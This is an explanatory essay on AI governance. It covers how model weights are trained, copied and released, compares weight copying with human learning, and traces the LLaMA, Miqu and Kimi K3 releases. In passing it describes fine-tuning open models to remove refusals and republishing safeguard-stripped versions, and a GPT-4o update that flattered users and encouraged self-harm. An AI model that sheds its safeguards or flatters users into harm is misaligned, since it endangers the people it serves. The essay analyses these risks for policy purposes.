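# How copying model weights speeds the spread of frontier AI, and how much time it leaves for governance

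## What are model weights, and why does sharing them matter for governance?

Model weights are the numbers produced by training an AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights, a short program for combining them and suitable hardware can run the model. Developers store the weights in very large files, which can be copied exactly, like any other computer file. Some developers publish these files for anyone to download, while others guard them closely and sell access to the model as a service. Whether developers should publish their weights, and who should decide, has become one of the main disputes in AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, agencies and company rules for managing the risks of AI.

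### How training produces weights

Today's large models are neural networks: layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and sends on a figure that depends on the sum. A weight is therefore the strength of one connection. (Descriptions of models usually count "parameters", which are the weights plus a few other learned numbers.)

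At the start of training the weights are random and the output is gibberish. The training program feeds in a piece of text, compares the network's guess at the next word with the word that actually came next, and measures the error. For every weight, it then works out which way a small change would reduce the error, and makes that change:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight)

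After training on billions or trillions of examples, the network predicts text well enough to write essays and computer code. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and the only known ways to get them are to train the network or to copy them from someone who has.

Training a frontier model is expensive. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that the first and most compute-intensive stage occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators (specialised chips such as GPUs) for weeks or months, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Working out what to train costs even more. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI, the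 maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research. Budgets have since grown greatly. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These figures cover the company's whole computing bill, not the price of a single model.

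Such spending produces a file. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The download was 1.56 terabytes, as the software developer Simon Willison noted that day in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). It fits on a two-terabyte drive and can be downloaded in hours over a fast connection. Whoever copies it gets the full model without paying for the final training run or the failed experiments that came before. They do not get the training data or the know-how, so they are not much closer to building the next model from scratch.

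Holders of a finished file can also change it cheaply, and two kinds of change, quantization and fine-tuning, affect how models spread. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so the file shrinks and the model runs on less hardware, usually with some loss of quality. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes weights in a four-bit format, with the later stages of training adapted to it. In the common 16-bit format, the same 2.8 trillion weights would take up about 5.6 terabytes. Fine-tuning trains a model further on a small, chosen set of examples, which alters its behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to write medical notes, and someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

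### Open-weight and closed models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers send their questions to servers run by the developer or a licensed host. Closed models vary in how much access customers get. Some companies, for example, let customers fine-tune a model through the service without giving them the weights.

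"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source", which in software implies that anyone may use, change and share the whole program. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and training code, and many attach conditions. Kimi K3's licence requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over 12 months, and Willison credits Moonshot for calling the model open-weight rather than open source. Such terms restrain people who want to obey the law, but others can ignore them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's open-weight models even though the licence forbade it.

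The important difference for governance is what the developer can still do after launch. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes keeping the most capable models from open release, lists what a company can do when it hosts its own model: monitor use, limit how many requests a customer sends, investigate abuse, cut off an account, improve the safeguards (the measures meant to stop misuse) and shut the model down. The company loses all of these powers over each copy that someone downloads.

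In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Because OpenAI hosts the model, it could restore the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published later in 2025. People now download that model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public library of models. If it had shown the same fault, OpenAI would have had to post a corrected file and ask people to switch.

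In the second, more drastic case, the US government ordered Anthropic on Friday 12 June 2026 to suspend all access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, which it did that night, as Fortune (2026) reported. The measure was blunt, but it worked within hours because one company controlled the weights. A similar order to Moonshot could not shut off Kimi K3, because Moonshot does not have sole control of that model's weights.

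A company that hosts a model can't always prevent misuse, because it has to notice misuse before it can act, and people do trick closed models into giving harmful answers. Companies also host models whose weights have been published. Willison counted seven already selling access to Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out, and each of them can watch and ban its own customers. But a customer banned by one company can go to another, or run a private copy that no company sees.

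### What irreversibility means

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call the release of weights "one-directional". A developer can release a closed model's weights at any later date but cannot take them back once they are public. This view has some credibility coming from their framework, since one of the two organisations behind it, Z.AI, is itself a Chinese developer of open-weight models. A developer who delays by mistake can still release the weights, with the loss of some months of benefit, but a mistaken release cannot be undone.

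After a model's weights are released, nobody can make sure that every copy is deleted or that every copy gets the latest fix. Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual users, but copies remain on other sites and private disks, and a motivated person will find one. The publisher can also issue a fix, but people who have the old file can ignore it.

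Users often want a dependable model that no provider can change or withdraw. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counts this among the benefits of open weights. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 in an evening, but a laboratory that had built its work on a downloaded model would have been unaffected. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties, drawn from earlier work, that set open-weight models apart. Two are that the developer can no longer withdraw access or monitor use. The other three (broader access, easier customisation, and the ability to adapt and run the model locally) are the reasons people download such models, and a developer cannot offer them in full while keeping the power to withdraw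 and monitor.

### Two meanings of "weight sharing"

The phrase "weight sharing" also appears in discussions of why digital systems might come to know more than people do. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, uses both ideas together. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) starts from the fact that exactly the same model can run on different machines. What the model has learned can therefore survive the loss of any one machine, whereas a person's knowledge is lost when they die unless they have taught it to someone else.

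His other point concerns learning. Thousands of identical copies can each study different data. Each works out how its weights ought to change, and all of them then adopt the average of those changes:

new weights = old weights + average of the changes from all copies

The averaging makes sense because the copies start out the same, so a given weight does the same job in each. The connections in two human brains don't match up this way. In the abstract of a 2025 lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, Hinton says the copies are millions of times better than people at sharing information.

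Pooling of this kind helps explain how a model becomes capable. It usually happens inside one developer's data centres, among copies the developer already has, and doesn't give the model to anyone new. In governance debates, sharing weights means copying a finished model to new holders. A developer could do a great deal of pooling without sharing weights in this sense.

### How weights get out

The simplest way for weights to spread is for the developer to publish them. Weights can also leak, when someone with legitimate access passes the file on, or be stolen by someone who breaks into a network or bribes an employee. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they judge that data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. They add that a stolen closed model could be worse than a published one, because its developer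 would not have prepared it for use outside its own service.

The remaining route, imitation, does not require copying the weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work by others, to transfer what a group of large models had learned into one that was cheaper to run. In that work, the same people owned the teacher and the student. But a student needs only the teacher's answers, which developers of closed models sell to customers. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had drawn more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. The student has different weights from the teacher and normally only part of its ability, but for many purposes that is enough to make it a substitute, meaning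 another model that can do the job well enough. Distillation alone cannot surpass the best existing models, since it needs one of them to copy from.

### Possession, use and adoption

Model weights do nothing while they sit on a disk, so it helps to separate three stages in a model's spread. Possession is holding the weights, use is being able to run them, and adoption is working the model into what people and organisations do.

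Anyone with a large disk can keep a copy of Kimi K3, but running it is much harder. The hardware listed as compatible on its page in Dell's model catalogue is a data-centre server with NVIDIA accelerators, which few households own. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the risk of misuse from the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. They add that these actors can remove the safeguards and publish the altered version, which ordinary users can then download. Download counts, the figure people quote most often, at best measure how many people have a model, not how many can run it.

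Adoption depends on training, budgets, trust and habit, and varies widely. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 percent does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Wide adoption also matters more for the benefits of AI than for its harms. One group that can run a model may be enough for a serious cyberattack, but a health service gets little out of a model until thousands of its staff have changed how they work.

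### The argument from speed

Many people who worry about open weights rely on some version of the following argument. In it, the "frontier" means the most capable models at a given time, and the "release lag" is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well.

1. Copying weights is fast and exact, so each new holder gets everything the original can do.
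2. Nobody can recall the copies.
3. Open-weight models follow the closed frontier closely, so what only a few companies' models can do today, anyone's copy will do after a short lag.
4. Legislatures, agencies and defenders need longer than that lag to respond.
5. So control must come before release or not at all.

The first two steps are true of any file, whether it is a photograph or the weights of Kimi K3. Someone who receives a copy of the weights may not have the chips to run the model.

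Step 3 is an empirical claim about the industry, and the answer can change with each major release. AISI put the lag for cyber skills at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. It treats the lag as time for defenders who have the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities reach people without the same safeguards. The concern is proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to actors who did not have it.

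Step 4 is also empirical. It compares the lag with several different durations, such as the time a parliament takes to draft a statute and the time a bank takes to patch its servers. Özcan and colleagues write that governance is "still trailing behind", which may be true of the parliament but not of the bank.

The last step is an inference that doesn't follow from the four above it alone. One missing premise is that nothing useful can be done after release. Tse and colleagues don't claim this, since they want measures that either take effect before release or keep working once the weights are public. Another missing premise is that someone can exercise control before release. One developer's caution achieves little if a rival has already published a substitute, and Özcan and colleagues observe that a model one company considers too dangerous to release openly can come from another company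 with minimal evaluation.

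## How does copying weights compare with the way people pass on knowledge?

Geoffrey Hinton has said in many talks and interviews that copying a model's weights passes on knowledge millions or billions of times faster than teaching a person. Whether his figures apply to the spread of released models depends on what the bits in his comparison measure.

### Mortal computation

Hinton's argument starts with hardware. Digital computers are built to follow their instructions in exactly the same way, so a program can move from one machine to another, but this takes precise manufacturing and a lot of energy. Hinton considers giving up this uniformity. Very low-power analogue hardware could learn to exploit the quirks of its own circuits, much as a brain does, but whatever it learned would work only on those circuits. Hinton calls this "mortal" computation because the knowledge dies with the hardware.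 *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), which proposes a learning method that might suit such machines, also notes that they might save a lot of energy but that a trained system could no longer be copied to millions of devices.

Brains are mortal in this sense. In a 2025 podcast transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton says that seeing all the connection strengths in another person's brain "wouldn't do me any good". A teacher can only produce behaviour, mostly sentences, and the pupil's brain has to change until it can produce something similar. Machines can also learn this way, through distillation, but a copied model doesn't need to.

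*The Cultural Niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes how the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland lost the knowledge of how to make kayaks and bows when an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older people. The survivors went without both for some forty years, until Inuit from around Baffin Island arrived and taught them again. If they'd had a stored copy of the knowledge and a way to load it, as a computer loads model weights, they could have recovered these skills without waiting for a teacher.

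### How fast people communicate

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), an interview transcript, Hinton puts a sentence at about 100 bits and says that copies of a model with a trillion weights can share trillions of bits when they average what each has learned. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* gives a more careful figure, "of the order of a trillion bits". In the podcast on The Singju Post, Hinton adds that people are lucky to manage 10 bits a second and that machines are billions of times better at sharing, though a trillion bits a second divided by 10 is a hundred billion. The University of Bristol's lecture abstract says millions. These multiples are rough illustrations, for which Hinton gives no measurements.

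The 100-bit figure is reasonable, though. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that each letter of ordinary English carries about one bit, because readers can often predict the next letter. A sentence of 20 five-letter words would therefore hold about 100 bits.

Coupé, Oh, Dediu and Pellegrino found in 2019 that speech conveys roughly 39 bits a second in all 17 languages they studied. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019), they used recordings of ten native speakers of each language reading 15 short texts aloud, and multiplied the number of syllables per second by the average information in a syllable. Spanish speakers say more syllables per second than Vietnamese speakers, but each syllable carries less information. Readers of Language Log's *Speed vs. efficiency in speech production and reception*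 (2019) objected that the sample leaves out several of the largest language families, and that its Indo-European languages all come from Europe. That's a fair objection to calling the rate universal, but it matters little when comparing speech with a fibre-optic cable.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) arrive at a lower figure, about 10 bits a second, for most of what people do. A very good typist produces 120 words a minute, which is ten letters a second, and so ten bits. In blindfolded Rubik's cube contests, competitors memorise the cube before solving it. The cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, so picking out one takes 65 bits. A record holder memorised the cube in 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards reached 18 bits a second, and a lecturer who talks at the recommended 160 words a minute conveys 13 bits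 a second.

This last figure is a third of what Coupé and colleagues found for speech. The people in their recordings probably read faster than a lecturer should. The linguists also scored each syllable only by how well the previous one predicts it, whereas Shannon's estimate lets the reader use everything earlier in the text. More context makes the next syllable easier to guess, so it carries less information.

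Both numbers leave out part of what a learner may pick up. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on connecting brains to computers, points out that the 10 bits count only distinctions that change the result of the task. If a typist hits a key harder, the text stays the same, so the extra force isn't counted. But an apprentice potter may be watching for how hard the master presses.

Watching also brings in far more raw data than listening. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve can carry up to 100 megabits a second, but argue that the brain keeps almost none of it. In one example they discuss, growing up surrounded by vertical stripes partly rewired kittens' visual cortex, but the kittens learned only that lines come in a narrower range of angles than usual, which amounts to 2 bits. This shows that a visible change in the brain need not contain much information. It doesn't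 settle how much an apprentice takes in during a year in a workshop, where there is more to learn.

### Sending Kimi K3

Kimi K3, the large open-weight model whose files Willison put at 1.56 terabytes, gives the comparison a definite size. There are eight bits in a byte, so:

1.56 × 10^12 bytes × 8 ≈ 1.25 × 10^13 bits

Dividing this by the speed of a channel gives the time to send it.

| Channel | Bits per second | Time |
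|---|---|---|
| Data-centre link | 10 billion | 21 minutes |
| Fast home or office connection | 1 billion | 3.5 hours |
| Slower home connection | 100 million | 1.4 days |
| Speech, as Coupé and colleagues measured it | 39 | about 10,000 years |
| Human behaviour, by Zheng and Meister's estimate | 10 | about 40,000 years |

The first three rows assume that the line always runs at full speed, which is rare in real downloads, and the last two assume a person who never sleeps. A listener could not use a model read aloud as 2.8 trillion numbers. The table compares the capacity of the channels. To compare the spread of knowledge, we also need to know how much of the file is knowledge.

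### How much of the file is knowledge?

A large file doesn't necessarily hold much information, and two research groups have tried to measure how much a language model's weights can hold. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, trained models on invented biographies and worked out how many of the facts the models had stored. They found a limit of about 2 bits per weight when training repeated each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it repeated each fact 100 times. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorised, and found a limit of about 3.6 bits per weight.

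Kimi K3's file uses about 4.5 bits for each weight. If each weight can hold 2 bits of knowledge, the model could hold 5.6 × 10^12 bits, a little under half the size of the file. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold about four fifths of the file's size. Speaking these amounts aloud would take about 4,500 and 8,200 years respectively, compared with 10,000 years for the whole file.

These are upper limits, and they come from models far smaller than Kimi K3. Most of the experiments also stored weights at higher precision. When Allen-Zhu and Li compressed trained models to four bits per weight, the models lost more than half their capacity, though this may not apply to Kimi K3, whose training prepared it for that format. Suppose, pessimistically, that only a hundredth of the file is what a person would call knowledge. Reading that part aloud without a break would still take a century. A thousandth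 of the file would take ten years, or thirty at eight hours a day. Copying the weights is still faster under any plausible estimate of how much of the file is wasted space.

Brains also seem to have far more storage capacity than they use. Zheng and Meister estimate that the connections in a human brain could store up to 50 terabytes, over 30 times the size of Kimi K3. But someone who took in 10 bits a second, day and night, for 100 years would gather less than 4 gigabytes, and the genome adds at most 0.8 gigabytes. If this is right, comparing a brain with a model by storage capacity is badly misleading, and it would be better to compare how much information each has taken in.

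Hinton's figure of a trillion bits needs a larger correction than the file does, because it counts all the numbers that copies of a model exchange when they pool their learning, and most of those numbers barely matter. *Deep Gradient Compression* (Lin et al., 2018) showed this with machines that sent only the largest changes at each step and saved up the small ones until they were large enough to send. This cut the traffic by a factor of between 270 and 600 without making the trained models less accurate. Dividing a trillion bits by 600 leaves about 1.7 billion, or 17 million of Hinton's sentences. I would not trust "billions of times" on this evidence, but the machines still share far more than people do.

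Pooling also works only between matching models, so the weights of Kimi K3 and Claude can't be averaged. People can sometimes merge fine-tuned versions of a single model because those versions start from the same weights. *Model Soups* (Wortsman et al., 2022) averaged the weights of several separately fine-tuned versions, and the result was often more accurate than the best single version. Strangers who download the same open-weight model can therefore combine some of their improvements by swapping files, without the developer's help. Models with different designs have to learn from each other's outputs, as people do.

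In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton calls publishing model weights "crazy" because other people can take a large model and fine-tune it, and he mentions designing new viruses as a possible use. His objection doesn't depend on bandwidth, since it applies whether the download takes 21 minutes or a week.

### What inexact copying adds

People copy slowly and make mistakes, yet human groups have built up skills that no member could have invented alone. Boyd and Richerson argue in *Not by Genes Alone* (2005) that this doesn't require accurate copying. A child learning to speak hears sentences, not the parents' rules of grammar, and works out rules that give much the same results. And if learners tend to adopt whatever most people around them do, individual mistakes largely cancel out and the tradition stays stable.

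Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a model of how errors can even lead to improvement. In a group of N people, everyone in the new generation tries to copy the most skilled person of the last. Most do worse than that person, and a few, by luck or insight, do better. Call the typical shortfall α and the spread of results among learners β. The average skill of the group then changes in each generation by:

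change in average skill = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from bad copying. The second is the gain from having many learners, since a larger group is more likely to include someone who beats the old master, and the next generation copies that person. The skill decays if the group is too small for the gain to outweigh the loss. The minimum size is about 83 people for a skill where α is five times β, and about 1,700 for a harder skill where α is eight times β.

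Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago, and whose people later gave up bone tools and fishing. Vaesen and colleagues dispute this in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016), arguing that the archaeological evidence doesn't show the link and that such models rest on doubtful assumptions about how people learn. The formula is still useful for seeing what exact copying would do. If every learner matches the master perfectly, α and β are both zero, so the group neither loses skill nor gains it.

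Copies of a model are identical, so the ten-thousandth download of Kimi K3 can do exactly what the first could, and any weakness someone finds in one copy is present in all the others. Anything new has to come from further training or from what people do with the model.

Copying a model's weights adds nothing new in itself, but it gives people a reliable base for later changes. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission Fidelity Is the Key to the Build-Up of Cumulative Culture*, simulated groups that could invent, refine and combine traits, and that sometimes failed to pass them on. Small increases in the reliability of transmission led to much larger and longer-lasting cultures, and mattered more than the rate of invention. A group that loses traits quickly has few to combine. Open-weight models have both reliable transmission and a source of new traits. The published file preserves the starting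 point exactly, and thousands of users then fine-tune it in different directions and publish some of the results.

Books can also be copied exactly, and digital books travel as fast as any other file. But a book has no effect until somebody reads it, and Zheng and Meister estimate reading speed at 28 to 45 bits a second. A medical textbook could reach every phone in a country in an afternoon, but the country would still need years to train its doctors. A model can answer medical questions as soon as it is loaded on suitable hardware. Being usable immediately matters more for the spread of ability than being quick to download, which is also true of the textbook.

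### Tacit knowledge and the spread of weapons

Reading isn't always enough to learn a skill. People can't fully put some of their skills into words, including how to ride a bicycle and many skills used in science. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge.

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had built the first and described it in print. Collins found no one who had made the laser work from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who had already built one. Contact with a well-informed go-between who had not built one didn't help.

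Part of the reason is that experts don't know which details matter. In later work, Collins described a builder who kept certain electrical leads short only because they were short in the laser he was copying. His laser wouldn't have worked with longer leads, but neither he nor his source knew that at the time, so neither could have written it down.

MacKenzie and Spinardi applied this idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), which draws on interviews with American weapon designers. They argue that the designers depend on judgement they acquired over years of work and testing beside older colleagues. If so, drawings and computer programs don't preserve the ability to design a bomb, and a world that stopped designing them for a generation could partly lose it.

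The history of the atomic bomb gives them some support. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, a little over two years after the Los Alamos laboratory opened. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years to test its own after deciding on a crash programme in August 1945. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but Britain took more than five years to get from its decision to build a bomb, in January 1947, to its first test.

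However, dates like these can't separate the effect of know-how from that of materials. Both countries had to build reactors and produce plutonium before they could test anything, so even a team with perfect knowledge of the design would have had to wait. An American experiment in the 1960s suggests that good physicists can reconstruct more of the theory than the strongest version of the argument implies. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from unclassified sources, and within about three years they had a design that the laboratory judged credible. They never had to build it, so the experiment didn't test the practical skills needed to make a bomb.

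Tacit knowledge has probably been a stronger barrier in biology. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig et al., 2011) examines the Japanese cult that killed more than a dozen people by releasing the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo in 1993, it harmed nobody, partly because it had a harmless vaccine strain. Danzig and colleagues conclude that the cult lacked practical experience as well as the right strain, and that chemical weapons were easier for it to make.

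### How much of this barrier does a copied model remove?

A model's weights contain skills that nobody has written down. Moonshot's engineers couldn't list the rules Kimi K3 uses to write a computer program, any more than a cyclist could explain how to balance, but anyone who copies the file gets the skill without any contact with the engineers. Copying therefore replaces apprenticeship for this kind of ability, and the laboratories Collins studied had no equivalent.

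A copied model replaces the most human expertise when the whole task happens on a computer. Leaked hacking tools are a precedent. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools that experts widely attribute to the US National Security Agency. Four weeks later, the WannaCry attack used one of them, EternalBlue, to spread across computers around the world. Whoever launched WannaCry did not need to know how to find the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. But EternalBlue could exploit only that flaw, and Microsoft had issued a fix a month before the leak. A general model that is good at finding flaws can look for others after the first is fixed. Its new owner still needs hardware, enough competence to run it, and some judgement about what to ask for.

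Laboratory work is harder to judge. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) asked practical questions about experiments that had gone wrong, which specialists normally learn to answer by working in the lab. Expert virologists scored 22 percent on questions in their own fields, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 percent. Evidently, a fair amount of knowledge that looked tacit can be put into words when a model is available to answer any question at any hour.

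A language model can score highly on written questions and still give beginners little measurable help in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted a series of laboratory tasks similar to those for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Some could use language models and the rest had only the internet. About 5 percent of the group with models completed the core series, against 7 percent of the internet-only group. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but by margins that could be due to chance. The trial is weak evidence about today's models, which are much more capable than those of mid-2025.

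A copied model removes less of the work of building nuclear weapons, because design was never the largest part of that work. According to Schwartz's *Atomic Audit* (1998), a history of what American nuclear weapons cost, Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs, accounted for about 4 percent of Manhattan Project spending. More than 80 percent went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced the uranium and plutonium.

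## How quickly do released or leaked weights spread, and who can run them?

Model weights have left their developers' control through both leaks and planned releases, and in both cases copies spread within days. How soon people could run them depended mostly on the model's size.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters. Meta published the code for running them but gave the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. On 3 March someone posted a torrent of all four models on the message board 4chan. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so there is no central server to switch off. Another person then suggested on Meta's GitHub page that Meta add the torrent link to its instructions to save bandwidth.

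On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a programmer, published llama.cpp, a small program that ran the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on a MacBook. It stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which cut the file from about 13 gigabytes to 4. Within days other programmers had the model working on a Pixel phone and, at about ten seconds a word, on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card.

Meta had not trained LLaMA to follow instructions, but other people could add that cheaply. On 13 March a group at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of the smallest model. The group had paid OpenAI less than $500 for 52,000 sample instructions and answers from one of its models, and the fine-tuning took three hours on eight rented accelerators, for less than $100. Another programmer soon reproduced the result on a single gaming card. At the end of the month a group of university researchers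 announced Vicuna, which they had fine-tuned for about $300 on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Meta's licence barred them from passing on its weights, so they published only the differences:

Vicuna's weights = LLaMA's weights + published differences

Anyone with a copy of LLaMA, leaked or not, could do the addition.

Around 20 March Meta began sending copyright notices. GitHub took down a popular download script, and Hugging Face removed copies of the weights. Stanford closed its public demonstration of Alpaca, citing hosting costs and weak content filters. On 6 June US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, saying the company should have known LLaMA would spread widely and asking how it had assessed the risks beforehand. Six weeks later Meta released Llama 2, its successor, which anyone could download and most companies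 could use commercially.

Meta's legal measures had some effect. In April 2023 the company Together and its partners began recreating 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of LLaMA's training data, so that businesses could have a similar model without breaking Meta's terms. But the torrent kept working, and Alpaca's data and training recipe were already public when Stanford withdrew its demonstration.

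### The Mistral leak

On 28 January 2024 an account called Miqu Dev uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model to Hugging Face without saying where it came from. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which the French company Mistral offered only as a hosted service. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. Mistral had built that model by further training Llama 2, which Meta had given away.

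Mensch described the leaked copy as watermarked. A watermark is a hidden mark that can help a company trace a leak to a customer, but it doesn't stop anyone from running the file. Mistral did not force the model off Hugging Face, and Mensch suggested in a comment there that the uploader might consider attribution.

Miqu Dev had uploaded only quantized versions, which are awkward to fine-tune. Within days, users converted one back to the 16-bit format that most training software expects. The conversion could not restore the precision that quantization had removed, but people could still fine-tune the model and merge it with others. Mistral limited its commercial loss by launching a stronger model, Mistral Large, less than a month after the leak.

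Both leaks happened after the developer had shared the weights with outsiders, approved researchers in one case and a customer in the other. They therefore don't show how well a company can protect weights that never leave its own servers.

### Kimi K3, day by day

Moonshot AI announced the release of Kimi K3's weights in advance, so many of the people who would run the model had time to prepare. On 16 July 2026, it announced the model and made it available to customers through its website, apps and paid service. It promised to release the weights by 27 July and said it was already working with hosting companies and the maintainers of open-source software.

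That software mattered because existing programs could not run K3's unusual design efficiently. On 22 July vLLM (2026), a project that makes free software for running models on servers, announced that it was preparing to support K3 on the day of release, partly using code from Moonshot. At least one hosting company, Baseten, also received the weights early and used the time to get them running.

Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July. Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that it published some of its training software with them. vLLM and a rival project, SGLang, released their finished code the same day. According to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), a companion program called Miles could already train the model further. Google Cloud published instructions for running K3 on its rented machines. The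 cloud company DigitalOcean also began selling access to K3 immediately, although Dieu and Murthy (2026) write in *Under the Hood* that this took substantial work across several teams.

A host didn't need a deal with Moonshot to serve the model this quickly. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* reports that the company also served it on 27 July, using the same public download as everyone else. Umans gives much of the credit to vLLM and SGLang, so it still benefited from the eleven days of preparation. People who stole a closed model with an equally unusual design might have to write the software to run it themselves, unless they also stole the developer's code.

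By 28 July volunteers were sharing smaller versions. GrEarl's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* describes one that stores most of the weights in about 2.6 bits each and takes up 929 gigabytes, three fifths of the original. An earlier upload contained errors that would have stopped it from loading. Redoing the compression took 38.5 minutes on rented hardware and, by GrEarl's account, cost $7.66. GrEarl doesn't own a machine large enough to run the result, but another user ran it that same day on a rented server with eight accelerators, at about 17 tokens a second, somewhat faster than most people read.

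The next release went much the same way. vLLM also had software ready on release day for K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### How long developers wait before publishing weights

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares five models by the time between their announcement and the publication of their weights. The table adds the hardware needed to run the largest version of each, based mainly on developers' guidance.

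| Model | Announced | Days until weights | Hardware for the largest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 264 | A PC with a good graphics card |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 0 | A server with eight accelerators |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 0 | One or two such servers |
| gpt-oss | 2025 | 0 | One 80-gigabyte accelerator |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 11 | A server with eight recent large-memory accelerators |

OpenAI feared misuse of GPT-2, so it released the weights in stages while it watched for harm. Two graduate students published their own version 75 days before OpenAI released the last of the weights, which made the delay shorter in practice. Moonshot's eleven-day delay was for preparation, and the model was already on sale. LLaMA's weights leaked seven days after Meta announced the model.

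These five cases can't show how long developers usually wait, as Commey acknowledges. The wait is also measured from the announcement, when a developer may have been using the model privately for months. Commey recommends recording four dates for every model: its announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of its weights, and the first day a particular kind of user can run it. Developers announce the first three. The last is different for a hospital and a criminal group, and nobody records it systematically.

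### What downloads and descendants reveal

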